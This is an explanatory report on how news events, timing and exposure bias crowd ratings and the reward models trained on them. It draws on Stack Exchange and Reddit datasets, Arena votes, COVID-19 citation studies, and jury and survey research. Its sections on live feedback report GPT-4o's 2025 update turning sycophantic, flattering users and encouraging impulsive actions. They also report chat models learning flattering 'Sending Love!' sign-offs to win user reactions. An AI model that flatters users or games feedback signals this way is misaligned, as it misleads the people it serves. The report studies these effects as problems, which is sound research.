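# How news events and timing distort crowd ratings and the reward models trained on them

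## How crowd feedback becomes a training signal

Crowd feedback is a record of how large numbers of people respond to content, such as the links they click, the stars they give a film, the upvotes they give a comment, and the thumbs-up or thumbs-down they give a chatbot's answer. Websites use it to decide what to show next. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also use it to train a reward model, which learns from human preferences to score outputs. They then use the scores to train another model or to select among that model's outputs.

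Someone who rates an answer about vaccines during an outbreak has different things in mind than someone who rates the same answer a year later, and more people are likely to read the answer during the outbreak. Whether differences like these affect the reward model depends on how developers collect the feedback and what they leave out of the record.

### Kinds of feedback

Clicks, replies, shares and upvotes are engagement signals, meaning recorded actions that a developer treats as evidence of preference. A click is weak evidence because it shows only that a person opened an item, and the developer has to infer that the person wanted it. A star rating is a more explicit signal. It is an absolute rating, in which the rater judges one item against their own standard. A thumbs up or down is an absolute rating with only two values.

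In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two items and picks the better one. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of his course on training language models, gives the example of ChatGPT showing a user two answers side by side. Another example is Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), a public website where visitors put a question to two AI models and vote on the replies. Each vote in the data LMArena (2025) released has one of four outcomes: the first model wins, the second wins, a tie, or "both bad". "Both bad" is an absolute rating collected through a pairwise vote. According to Lambert, almost everyone trains on pairwise choices, reduced to one "chosen" and one "rejected" answer, and keeps the ratings separately.

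Judgments also differ in who asked for them. People leave found judgments on a platform while using it for their own purposes. Elicited judgments are answers to a question that a developer put to a rater. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used both in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They first trained preference models (their name for reward models) on public data that included votes from Stack Exchange and Reddit. To elicit feedback, they used an interface that showed people two answers and typically asked for the more helpful and honest one. Arena votes fall between the two, since the site asks for the vote but the visitor chooses what to ask and on which day.

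Feedback that users leave during ordinary chatbot use is cheap to collect but very sparse. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users of Meta's AI chatbot can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies received one. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for feedback in what users wrote instead. They had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages sampled from WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. About 82% expressed no explicit judgment of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

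With elicited judgments, the developer controls who rates what and when, but the labels are still noisy. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Three annotators compared each pair of replies. A reward model matched one annotator's label, picked at random, about 59% of the time before training on such pairs and 59 to 60% afterward. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, it matched their label 67% of the time before training and 71% afterward.

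### Fitting a reward model

The standard method for pairs goes back to a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer gets a score r, a single number, and the gap between two scores gives the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose answer A has a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The gap is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 in 100 raters would choose A. A gap of 2 gives 88 in 100, and a gap of zero gives an even split. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73 in 100. This matters a good deal for timing effects.

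To obtain the scores, developers usually replace an existing language model's output layer with one that produces a number. They run both answers of a labelled pair through the model and compute a loss, −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is small when the model already scores the chosen answer well above the rejected one. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. An optimiser then adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the loss, which in the second case means raising B's score relative to A's. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores come to reflect whatever features of the text correlated with being chosen.

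Votes and thumbs rate one response at a time, so developers either build pairs from them or use a loss that doesn't need pairs. Askell and colleagues built pairs from Stack Exchange answers. They scored each answer by rounding log2(1 + upvotes) and adding 1 if the person who asked the question had accepted the answer. An unaccepted answer with seven upvotes scores 3, and one with fifteen scores 4. They then paired answers to the same question that had different scores, which yielded 5.8 million training pairs.

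Han and colleagues trained a classifier on a million single replies, rather than pairs, to predict the probability of a Love reaction. They repeated the rare positive cases until these made up 10% of the data. Peng and colleagues sorted user feedback into four levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and trained a model to estimate the probability that a reply exceeds each of the first three levels. The reward is 1 plus the sum of those probabilities, so a reply with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 gets 2.6.

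### From a score to a model's behaviour

The next step is reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. The language model writes several responses to a prompt. The developers' system rates each response according to the reward signals, then updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. A simpler method uses the score to select training examples. Nie and colleagues generate a batch of candidate replies to a real user's message, keep the one with the highest reward if it clears a threshold, and train the chat model to imitate the replies they kept.

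Developers rarely rely on one reward. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and added the Love score at a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They also penalised the model for moving far from its starting point. When they randomly assigned live users to the three versions, the 0.1 version drew 9.7% more Love reactions than the 0 version, and the 0.3 version drew 28% more.

Strong optimisation for the Love score also produced repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often send a heart to close a conversation warmly, so hearts and farewells occur together in the data, and the language model learned to produce farewells. Nie and colleagues found the same problem with thumbs-up reactions, which users tended to give at the end of a chat, where thanks and flattery are common. The reward model therefore scored replies partly on whether they resembled messages from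 the point in a conversation when people gave feedback. This effect depends on timing within a conversation rather than the calendar date, and engineers can at least find the farewells in the text.

### What the record holds and what training drops

The Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP) contains 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments from 18 forums on subjects from cooking to law. Each record includes the original post, the text of both comments, their scores (upvotes minus downvotes, plus one), the time each comment was posted, and a label showing which comment was preferred.

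A copy of the dataset's documentation on HackMD includes a record from the cooking forum about the best way to take raspberries apart. A comment that suggests an enzyme has a score of 340, while one about raspberry stains has 166. The two comments appeared two seconds apart on 13 November 2021.

An earlier comment tends to collect more votes simply because more people see it. SHP therefore uses posting times to keep only pairs in which the later comment had the higher score, so that a head start cannot explain the difference. The raspberry pair qualifies because the higher-scoring enzyme comment was posted two seconds after the other.

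Comment times are used to pick the pairs but aren't passed on to the preference model. Stanford NLP's *SteamSHP-Large*, which was trained on SHP and a second dataset, takes as input only the post, response A, response B and the question of which is better. Even the full record dates only the comments and not the votes, so it doesn't show whether a score of 340 built up in an afternoon or over a year.

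Other pipelines are similar. The early Arena votes that LMArena released, covering 33,000 conversations from April to June 2023, have timestamps, so researchers can match them to events. Meta's reward models take in the conversation, the reply and, for the chat characters, some instructions. Peng and colleagues use the conversation history, the user's message and the response. Neither set of inputs has a field for the date or the day's news. The text may mention an event, but neither the text nor the label records how much attention the public was paying to it when the rater chose.

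Suppose raters compare two answers to a question about bank deposits, one of which dwells on bank failures. In ordinary weeks they split evenly, but in the week a large bank collapses, 80% prefer the answer about failures. If a quarter of the votes come from that week, the pooled preference is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 50%, or 57.5%. A reward model that isn't given the date can at best fit this average, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.30 in favour of the answer about failures, and it will apply that gap for as long as it is in use. The gap is too small for the week of the collapse, when the right gap is 1.39, and too large for every other week, when the right gap is zero.

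The numbers are invented, but it is plausible that preferences change, as they assume. Lambert lists drift during and after labelling as one way real preferences break the axioms that would justify a single fixed score. The reward models of Nie and colleagues also lost accuracy quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 predicted annotators' choices with 61% accuracy on the September batch of live-chat comparisons, but with only 50 to 51% accuracy, close to chance, on the next three batches. The chat models and the conversations also changed over those months, so the drop cannot be attributed to shifting tastes, and still less to the news. But it does mean that a reward model's scores can depend heavily on when its data was collected.

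### Live feedback in training

Developers train on reactions from ordinary users as well as on ratings they commission. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It later disclosed that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to a focus on short-term feedback. Because several changes were released together, the episode does not show how much of the sycophancy came from the user ratings.

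The practice has continued, but more cautiously. Nie and colleagues used two models of user reactions to help choose which replies the chat model should imitate. One predicts a thumbs-up, and the other predicts whether the user keeps chatting. They decided against using such models as a direct target for reinforcement learning.

The loop is much shorter at Cursor, which makes a code editor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes turning users' responses to the company's coding model into reward signals and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. With a cycle that short, each update draws on the users of a single morning or evening, though the news probably matters less for coding help than for some other uses.

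Developers have good reason to want fresh data. When Nie and colleagues trained the same starting model on prompts from recent traffic and on prompts from older versions, the model trained on recent prompts got 10.6% more engagement from active users. But fresh data covers fewer days, so any one event has a larger share of the votes.

Do crowds reward topicality in addition to quality (itself a disputed term), and does a reward model trained on their feedback inherit that preference? Topicality here means how closely a piece of content relates to what the public is paying attention to when the content is judged. Researchers have gathered a good deal of evidence on how timing affects crowds, but nobody appears to have directly measured how the news affects a reward model. Even if crowds do reward topicality, a reward model may not inherit the preference, because choices such as SHP's rule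 about later comments can remove one timing effect and leave another in place.

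## What it means to reward topicality rather than quality

Topical content is often good, so high ratings for it don't show that a crowd is rewarding topicality. Telling the two apart requires a definition of topicality that doesn't overlap with quality and a test that separates their effects.

Topicality depends on the date as well as the content. An explanation of deposit insurance from 2015 has little topicality in most weeks and a great deal in the week a bank fails, though nobody has edited it. A simple way to write this is

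T(x, t) = Σ a_k(x) · s_k(t)

where a_k(x) is the share of item x that concerns subject k, and s_k(t) is the share of public attention that subject k has at time t. Suppose 80% of the explanation concerns the safety of banks, and attention to that subject rises from 1% to 30%. Ignoring its other subjects, the item's topicality rises from 0.008 to 0.24. The content term stays the same throughout. The relevant public is the one the raters belong to, so a quarrel over tournament rules can be highly topical among chess players in a week when nobody else has heard of it.

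Four other properties are easy to confuse with topicality, but each can occur without it.

| Property | What it measures | Has the property but isn't topical | Topical but lacks the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recency | How lately someone made the item | A new article on medieval drainage | The 2015 explanation of deposit insurance, in the week a bank fails |
| Popularity | How many people read or like it | A pancake recipe with a million readers a year | The failed bank's last regulatory filing, which few people open |
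| Novelty | How far it differs from what readers have already seen | A new proof in a field with a dozen specialists | The fiftieth article with the same facts about an election |
| Relevance to a request | How well it answers what a person asked | Correct instructions for descaling a kettle | Remarks about the election in an answer about kettles |

Relevance is the hardest of these to separate from topicality, because the date can change what a request means. Someone who asks a chatbot "Is my money safe?" in the week of a bank failure is probably asking about the failure. An answer that covers the failure is more relevant that week than it would be a year later, and a rater who prefers it has judged well. But if the same rater prefers an answer about compound interest because it mentions the failed bank, the rater is rewarding topicality rather than quality.

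### A test for over-reward

If comparable readers with the same purpose would rate an item lower once attention had moved to other topics, though nothing in it had become false or useless, the drop reflects the part of the original rating that rewarded topicality.

The conditions rule out other reasons why ratings might fall. A bank failure brings anxious depositors to a finance site they would not otherwise visit. If they rate more generously than regular readers, the average rating will fall when they leave, even though nobody has changed their mind. Readers' purposes also change, since a depositor deciding whether to move money needs something different from a student writing an essay. Some content also goes out of date.

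Raters may also become stricter about everything over the same months, so a researcher has to compare the fall in topical items' ratings with the change in ratings of non-topical items of the same age. Some online communities vote again on old posts a year or more later, which is fairly close to this test.

If ratings fall after a subject leaves the news, that shows attention affected them, but not which rating was more accurate. Readers might have rated a report on pandemic preparedness lower in 2018 than in 2020, and the 2020 readers were arguably the better judges. Calling the difference over-reward assumes that people judge better when a subject is out of the news. That seems reasonable for celebrity scandals, but much less so for risks that people neglect until something goes wrong.

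### Hard cases

Residents rate a page of evacuation routes very highly while a hurricane approaches, and hardly anyone rates it highly a month later. The page is useless once the storm has passed, so the higher earlier ratings aren't over-reward. A general guide to packing an emergency bag stays useful, so if people planning for a future storm rate it lower in a quiet month than similar people did in a stormy one, the difference counts as over-reward.

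A careful explainer of a bank failure might include an account of how rising interest rates reduced the value of the bank's bonds, which will still be useful in a year, and a guess about what regulators will announce on Monday, which won't be. The fair comparison is between students who read the lasting part during the crisis and students who read it later. If the later students rate it lower, the crisis inflated the earlier rating, so even an explainer that deserves a high rating in both periods can be over-rewarded.

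A weak opinion piece on the same failure may get a high vote total only because many people saw it. Suppose 4,000 people read the piece in the week of the failure and 10% upvote it, which gives 400 votes. In a quiet week, 500 people read a much better article on another subject and 40% upvote it, which gives 200. Ranking the two by total votes puts the weaker piece first. If readers a year later would still upvote the opinion piece at a rate of 10%, no individual reader over-rewarded it. The over-reward comes from ranking by total votes, and a site that records views can correct it by dividing each piece's votes by its views.

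A correct and important proof that nobody is discussing gets no bonus for topicality, and it can rank lower because topical items do. But the proof would probably get few votes in any week, since few people can follow it. Its low total is due mostly to its narrow audience and only a little to the news.

### Citations to COVID-19 papers

Citations to research on COVID-19 come close to a real trial of the test, because researchers have counted them both during the pandemic and after it. Ioannidis, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Covidization and decovidization of the scientific literature and scientific workforce*, used Scopus, a large database of scientific publications. Of the 100 most-cited papers from 2020, 92 concerned COVID-19 based on citations up to the end of that year, and 65 did based on citations up to August 2024. For papers from 2021, the number fell from 57 at the end of that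 year to 24 in August 2024.

These figures understate the change, because citations accumulate and a COVID-19 paper leaves the list only when another paper overtakes it. The monthly figures changed much more. COVID-19 papers received 37% of new citations to work published since the start of 2020 at the peak in April 2020. By mid-2024 they received 3%, slightly below their 3.6% share of the publications.

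Citations to COVID-19 papers would have declined even if nobody had over-rewarded them, so a fading topical reward doesn't explain the whole decline. Papers about COVID-19 are cited mostly by people writing about COVID-19, and there were fewer of them. Ioannidis and colleagues found that the subject's share of new publications fell from 4.7% in September 2021 to 1.9% in July 2024. Some early work also became less useful. The most-cited COVID-19 papers, according to *How COVID-19 affected academic publishing*, were early studies of hospital patients in Wuhan. Doctors needed those less once larger studies existed.

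Better evidence includes a measure of quality. Zdravkovic, Berger-Estilita and colleagues (2020), in *Scientific quality of COVID-19 and SARS CoV-2 publications*, compared research articles that three leading medical journals published from 12 March to 12 April 2020. They scored 13 articles on COVID-19 and 52 on other subjects against a 14-item checklist of research methods. The COVID-19 articles averaged 12.6 points out of 28 and the others 23.7. Some of that gap arose because articles received no points for items that didn't apply to them. With those items left out, the averages were 72% and 91%. At the end of April, the median COVID-19 article had 45 citations and the median article on another subject had 2.

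If scientists were rewarding topicality, we would expect the COVID-19 articles to have weaker methods and far more citations. But 38 of the 52 other articles were randomised trials, which take a long time to run, compared with one of the 13 on COVID-19. A description of a few dozen patients scores badly on a checklist of methods, but it may still have been the most useful thing a doctor could read in March 2020.

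The subject helped some papers more than others. In *How COVID-19 affected academic publishing*, which covers 17 million papers, COVID-19 journal articles averaged 16 citations, compared with about 4 for other articles from the same period. A small number of highly cited papers account for much of the difference. At least 100 citations went to 2.6% of the COVID-19 articles and 0.2% of the others. The shares with at least one citation were much closer, at 64% for COVID-19 articles and 53% for the others.

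Opinion pieces are the most convincing candidates for over-reward. Ioannidis and colleagues listed the 300 authors whose COVID-19 work had the greatest citation impact. Of these, 41 were journal editors, journalists or columnists, and another 23 owed most of their COVID-19 citations to opinion pieces, letters and short notes. Many of these pieces appeared very early, so the many later papers could cite them. This gave them the kind of head start that SHP's rule about later comments guards against, and it would have helped them even if readers had no preference for topical material.

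### Is topical reward an error?

The argument that it is an error has three premises:

1. The purpose of ratings is to track quality.
2. Topicality is not part of quality.
3. Topicality raises ratings.

If all three are true, topical items get higher ratings than they should. Each is open to attack.

Many ratings have some purpose other than tracking quality. A citation, for example, acknowledges a source that the author used. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, members vote posts up and down. The site's *Guide to norms on the Forum* describes a vote as a signal of what would be useful for others to read, and apart from a few prohibitions it lets members use their own criteria. What is useful to read this week can reasonably depend on this week's news. The assumption that ratings are meant to track quality fits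 better when a developer asks annotators which of two answers is more helpful. But a developer who trains a reward model on upvotes is treating them as evidence of quality, whatever the voters meant by them, so any mistake in doing so is the developer's.

This report defines quality as how well content serves its readers for a stated purpose, apart from the attention its subject happens to have, so topicality isn't part of quality by definition. A critic can reject this definition. Hurricanes get attention because they matter, so attention is some evidence that content on a subject will be useful. Attention can also create value directly, because someone who reads the article all their colleagues are discussing can join the conversation. That benefit disappears when the conversation moves on.

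If an article's purpose is defined narrowly, as helping readers follow this week's debate, the article is useless once the debate ends, and a lower rating later doesn't show that it was over-rewarded earlier. But anyone who can choose the purpose after seeing the ratings can explain away any fall in them, so researchers need to fix the purpose before they look at the data.

Whether topicality raises ratings has to be tested, and the answer could vary from place to place. Topicality could also lower ratings, because an event brings in more readers who know the subject and notice mistakes, and because people get tired of a story. Even where topical items rate higher, the event may have improved the content, for instance by prompting experts to write or editors to assign their best reporters. Quality would then be a confound, and the items should keep their high ratings after attention fades.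 Topical papers have a large advantage in the COVID-19 figures, but the figures can't show how much of it came from topicality itself.

### What karma is for

Members of the Effective Altruism Forum argued about the purpose of ratings in early 2023, after staff complained that karma, the score a post gets from votes, overrates posts that interest nearly everyone, especially those about the movement itself. More people feel able to vote on such posts, and most votes are upvotes, so the total rises with the number of voters. The ten highest-karma posts of 2022 were all about the community, though community posts received less than a third of that year's karma. Karma also affects which posts stay on the front page, where they collect more votes. The staff worried that specialist posts were disappearing before the people who needed them had seen them, and that authors would learn to write about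 whatever interested the most people.

The EA Forum team said a post about the site's font could easily outscore one about a problem with randomised trials. They added that this would happen no matter what members cared about most, because easier subjects attract more participation.

Some members thought karma was working properly. One said she could rely on high karma to identify posts that were interesting and accessible to a general reader. She thought it was too much to expect votes to measure quality, since most readers lack the expertise to judge a specialist post. Another asked what entitled the staff to decide which posts were more important.

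One of the staff replied that she didn't think karma had to reflect quality either, and that its main purpose was to order the front page so people would find the posts most useful to them. The remaining disagreement was over whether a single total of all readers' votes achieves this. It works well for a reader whose interests match the average but poorly for a specialist. A total also hides how divided readers were. As another commenter pointed out, 50 upvotes and 30 downvotes give the same score as 20 upvotes and no downvotes, if all votes have equal weight.

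The EA Forum team tried moving community posts into a separate section of the front page. In March 2023 it decided to keep the section, reporting overwhelmingly positive responses and no sign that members were missing important discussions. By May, according to the EA Forum's *Forum update* (2023), engagement with community posts had dropped a lot from its earlier peaks. Without a randomised comparison, the team had no good way to tell whether its change or a natural lull was responsible.

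This dispute was mainly about breadth of interest and only partly about news. The person who ran the forum's content until December 2021 often heard the same complaint in that role, before the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange with close ties to the movement, set off a wave of community posts. A post about fonts has a broad audience in any year, and similar readers would probably give it similar votes a year later, so it isn't a case of over-rewarding topicality.

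The mechanism still matters for topicality because news can temporarily give a narrow subject a broad audience. Few people have opinions about bank capital rules until a bank fails. For a week or two afterward, a post about them gets the advantage that a post about fonts always has. If the site stores only the vote total, the votes from those weeks count for as long as the post exists.

### The answer depends on the use

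People who run a front page have good reason to want some topicality, since visitors may well want to read about what happened that morning. Ranking a topical post too high is also a short-lived mistake. The EA Forum, like many sites, orders posts by both votes and recency, so the post moves down the page within days even if its score never changes.

A reward model may score answers for months after people cast the votes it was trained on. As in the earlier invented example, a preference from the week of a bank failure can therefore outlast the public's interest. A developer who wants a chatbot to keep up with events needs it to reflect what is topical on the day someone uses it. Old votes can't show what that is, though the developer could give the model the date and recent news. The problem is smaller for a company such as Cursor, which can retrain within hours, because public attention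 has had less time to shift.

Some preferences that raters form during a news event are worth keeping, even for developers who want to remove the effects of old news. After a bank fails, raters may start to favour answers that state the limit on deposit insurance and continue to favour them long after the story has left the news. Because those ratings don't fall when attention does, the preference counts as one for quality rather than topicality. A developer who discarded every vote from the week of the failure would lose this preference along with the temporary ones.

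## How a news event can change a rating

A bank failure can bring an article on deposit insurance more votes, change readers' opinions of it, or both. To keep the lasting effects of an event and discard the temporary ones, a developer first has to work out how the event affected the ratings.

### Four routes

| Route | Causal chain | Data that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Event → more people see the item → more votes | View counts. Votes rise in proportion to views, and the upvote rate stays the same. |
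| Audience | Event → different people arrive → the average rating changes | Rater identities. The average changes, but people who rate in both periods rate as before. |
| Interest | Event → the same people care more about the subject → they rate items on it higher | Repeated ratings by the same people. Items on the subject gain, whether well or badly made, and other items don't. |
| Standard | Event → the same people apply another standard → items that meet it gain on items that don't | Repeated ratings by the same people. Items with a particular feature gain, or ratings change on unrelated subjects too. |

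A news event often changes a rating by more than one route at once. On a site that displays scores, for instance, early votes can influence later voters, so extra exposure may change the upvote rate as well as the total.

Interest and standards are the hardest to tell apart, because both change how the same person rates the same item. After a bank fails, one reader might upvote anything about banks because the subject now matters to her. Another might start to expect financial advice to name its sources, and stop upvoting articles that don't. To separate these effects, a researcher could ask the same people to rate articles about banks and about other subjects, with and without sources, before and after the event. Greater interest would raise the ratings of bank articles whether or not they named sources, while a stricter standard would widen the gap in ratings between articles with sources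 and those without. The researcher would also need a comparison period with no event, since raters' standards can drift for other reasons.

### Views and votes

Suppose a post about bank regulation gets 10,000 views in a week when banks are in the news, and 3% of viewers upvote it, for a total of 300 votes. In a quiet week, it would get 2,000 views and 4% of viewers would upvote it, for a total of 80. The post gets almost four times as many votes in the news week, even though its upvote rate is a quarter lower.

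The difference of 220 votes has two parts. At the quiet week's rate of 4%, the 8,000 extra views would have added 320 votes. But the rate fell by one percentage point, which meant 100 fewer votes across the 10,000 views.

Dividing votes by views removes the effect of exposure, but the lower rate doesn't mean anyone thought less of the post. Suppose all the viewers in the quiet week were regular readers, and the viewers in the news week were 2,000 regulars and 8,000 newcomers. If the regulars upvoted at their usual 4%, they cast 80 votes and the newcomers cast the other 220, a rate of 2.75%. The change in audience then accounts for the whole drop.

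If the regulars instead upvoted at 6%, they supplied 120 votes, and the newcomers supplied 180 by upvoting at 2.25%. In that case the event made regular readers more favourable even though the overall rate fell. A site can tell whether this happened only if it records who saw the post as well as who voted for it.

A rise from 4% to 6% among regulars could come from greater interest in banks or from a more generous standard. Their votes on other posts would help distinguish the two. If they also rated gardening posts more generously, a change of standard is the better explanation.

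### When an event is a confound

An event is a confound when it changes both what people write and how readers rate it. Suppose a finance site collects equal numbers of answers from an ordinary week and from the week of a bank failure. In both weeks, mentioning deposit insurance has no effect on an answer's chance of winning an upvote. But the failure raises the share of answers that mention deposit insurance from 10% to 60%. It also brings in newcomers who upvote more freely, which raises the share of all answers that win an upvote from 40% to 60%.

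When an analyst pools the two weeks, 57% of the answers that mention deposit insurance have an upvote, compared with 46% of the rest. Mentioning it seems to raise the upvote rate by 11 points, but it had no effect on the votes. There would be no gap if the failure had changed only how often answers mentioned deposit insurance or only how often answers got upvotes.

An event that changes ratings but not the mix of content only adds noise. The ratings vary more, so an analyst needs more of them to detect a real preference, but the event doesn't bias the estimated effect of any feature of the content. The same event can be noise for one feature and a confound for another. If answers in the week of the failure are the same length as usual, the failure doesn't distort an estimate of how readers respond to length.

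News events also affect which items get rated, and this can make topical content look worse than it is. Suppose half of all articles are good, whether or not they are topical, and readers see an article only if it is topical or good. They will then rate equal numbers of good and bad topical articles, but only good non-topical ones. An analyst who has only the rated articles would conclude that topical articles are worse, even though they are just as good in the full set.

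An event can raise a rating by making the content more useful, as in the hurricane example. In that case, adjusting for the event removes a real difference in quality.

In the earlier example of paired answers about bank deposits, raters chose the answer about bank failures because of what it discussed. The event changed the size of a real preference, so the example fits none of these cases.

A confound is hidden when the data has no record of it. In the finance example, anyone with the dates could compare answers within each week and find no gap, but without the dates, the 11-point gap looks like a preference. Dates aren't always enough, because raters on the same day may have followed different news. Some content, such as writing about the collapse of FTX, also has no counterpart from a quiet week before the event.

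### Competing news and disaster relief

Researchers can avoid a hidden confound by using news whose timing is unrelated to the items people are judging. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) uses this method to test whether television coverage makes the US government more likely to send aid after a disaster abroad. Severe disasters attract both coverage and aid, and the available data captures only part of their severity, so a correlation between coverage and aid would be weak evidence that coverage leads to aid.

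A storm in India killed 250 people when there was little other news. The networks covered it, and two days later the US ambassador declared a disaster, which released aid. A similar storm there in May 1999 killed 278 people on the day of a school shooting near Atlanta. It received neither coverage nor aid.

"News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief" examines 5,212 natural disasters from 1968 to 2002. About 10% appeared on the networks' evening news, and about 20% received aid from the Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance. Disasters during the Olympic Games were about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and 5 to 6 points less likely to receive aid. A disaster during the Games had to kill an estimated three times as many people to have the same chance of aid as one at another time. The pattern was similar when competing news was measured by the minutes the networks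 gave to their top three stories. When those stories ran 2.4 minutes longer, disasters were 4 points less likely to be covered and 3 points less likely to receive aid.

The main objection is that a big story may distract officials directly, whether or not television covers the disaster. Eisensee and Strömberg checked this by leaving out the four most political Summer Games, and the estimate hardly changed. They also left out the one-third of each year's disasters that had the most competing news. The estimates were similar or larger, but some were too imprecise to be statistically significant.

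This objection matters less for content ratings, because under either explanation other news drew attention away from the disaster. If websites work the same way, a large event will reduce the number of votes unrelated items get. But the study is mostly about exposure, and it doesn't show whether officials who considered a disaster during the Olympics judged it differently.

### Crime news and jury sentences

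Juries are a better test of whether news changes judgment itself, because they have to decide every case before them. Philippe and Ouss (2017), in *No Hatred or Malice, Fear or Affection*, matched 16,342 convictions in French jury trials from 2004 to 2010 with the previous day's evening news on the two main television channels. French courts set trial dates months in advance, so the news on the eve of a verdict should be unrelated to the case. They counted crime stories, except those that mentioned trials or legislation.

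Sentences were 86 days (2.4%) longer on average when the news on the eve of the verdict included at least one crime story. Juries generally set sentences in whole years, so this is equivalent to an extra year for about one defendant in four. News from two or more days before the verdict had no detectable effect, and neither did news from the day after, which could not have influenced the jury. Stories about strikes, natural disasters and unemployment also made no difference, which counts against the idea that bad news just put jurors in a bad mood. In the counties with data on acquittals, crime news did not make convictions more likely.

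The study's design largely rules out exposure and audience as explanations. Courts draw jurors by lot, and lawyers can reject them but can't question them first. The effect was about the same size in trials that lasted more than a day, where the court had chosen the jury before the broadcast.

The remaining explanations are that the news made jurors more interested in a subject or that it changed their standard of comparison. Stories about murder did not lengthen sentences for murder, as they should have if jurors had come to care more about the kind of crime in the news. They were associated with shorter sentences for aggravated assault, perhaps because an assault seems less serious next to a killing. This looks more like a changed standard than greater interest, but the result comes from small subgroups and could easily be chance.

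The overall effect is surprisingly large, since only about two of the nine jurors in an ordinary trial had watched either broadcast, by the paper's estimate. Those two must have reacted strongly, or other jurors must have heard the same stories elsewhere. A few jurors can change the result because French juries vote repeatedly until a majority settles on one sentence. But the statistical evidence isn't overwhelming, because the difference between the effects of news from the day before and the day after just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.065).

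Philippe and Ouss found no effect of the news on professional judges sitting without a jury. If the same were true of content ratings, expert annotators would be less sensitive to the news than volunteers. However, the judges mostly tried less serious offences. The closest comparison is between defendants who were 15 at the time of the offence, who were tried by judges alone, and those who were 16, who were tried by juries. In that comparison, the difference between judges and juries was not statistically significant.

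### Events in the middle of a survey

Surveys are closer to crowd ratings because they collect answers from ordinary people over several weeks. If something unexpected happens partway through, a researcher can compare people who answered before it with people who answered after. *Unexpected Event during Survey Design* (Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, 2019) sets out the two main assumptions behind this comparison.

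One assumption, called excludability, is that the date of an interview affects the answers only through the event. The assumption fails if something else happens at the same time, as when the 2016 terrorist attack in Nice coincided with Bastille Day. It also fails if opinion was already changing, or if someone chose the timing, as when a newspaper holds back a scandal until it will do the most damage. Reactions to the event cause a different problem. After an attack, politicians make speeches and journalists choose how to cover it, so the researcher measures the combined effect of the attack and the reactions to it.

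The other assumption, temporal ignorability, means that when people answer is unrelated to what they would say. But retired people are often at home when an interviewer first calls, while busier people may take several attempts to reach, so they tend to answer later. Interviewers may also finish one region before they start the next. The event can also change who is willing to take part.

Muñoz and colleagues illustrate these problems with the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in January 2015, which took place during the French part of a European survey. Respondents interviewed after the attack rated their satisfaction with the government 0.88 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 10, than those interviewed before it. But the later respondents were also younger, better educated, harder to reach and less likely to have voted for the governing party. Muñoz and colleagues then used only interviews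 within 20 days of the attack, weighted the earlier respondents to resemble the later ones, and adjusted for region. This reduced the sample from 1,867 people to 301. The estimate rose to 1.07 points because the differences between the groups had made the effect look smaller.

Wider tests of the design often give less reassuring results. *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs* reports more than 45 million placebo tests on surveys from 40 countries. Standard methods produced false positives at more than twice the intended 5% rate, mainly because the mix of respondents changed during fieldwork and opinions were already shifting.

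Results from a single event can also mislead. An earlier study found that Italians became much more favourable to immigration after a shipwreck near Lampedusa killed migrants in 2013. *The case for multiple UESDs and an application to migrant deaths* (Frese, 2025) repeated the analysis for 15 later shipwrecks, with 101,940 responses in all, and found no general effect.

In 49 of the 206 studies reviewed in *Unexpected events and causal inference*, people could see the event coming, as with Ramadan and International Women's Day. People may change their answers before a scheduled event, which makes the group surveyed before it a less reliable comparison. According to the review, a jump in public attention doesn't prove that an event was a surprise either, since attention to American Independence Day jumps every July.

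Bertoli, Jakli and Pascoe (2026), in *Analyzing the impact of events through surveys*, divide the possible bias in a before-and-after comparison into four parts: differences between the two groups of respondents, other changes over time, anticipation of the event, and changes in how honestly or carefully people answer. A survey researcher who wants to know whether an event changed people's minds would want to remove the effect of a change in who responds. But when a website or a reward model uses the ratings, that change is one of the ways news affects them, since newcomers' votes count like any others.

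Asking the same people twice removes differences between the groups, but Bertoli and colleagues point out that people may repeat their earlier answers, which would make the event's effect look too small. This would be a particular problem for content ratings, since a rater who recognises an article may remember the score they gave it.

### From courts and surveys to content

The sentencing study is good evidence that irrelevant news from the night before can change how people judge a case. It doesn't show that people favour topical content, because the jurors were deciding how severely to punish a defendant, not rating anything about the news. Surveys don't show this either, because respondents give their opinions on a subject, and someone who becomes more worried about terrorism won't necessarily think better of an article about it.

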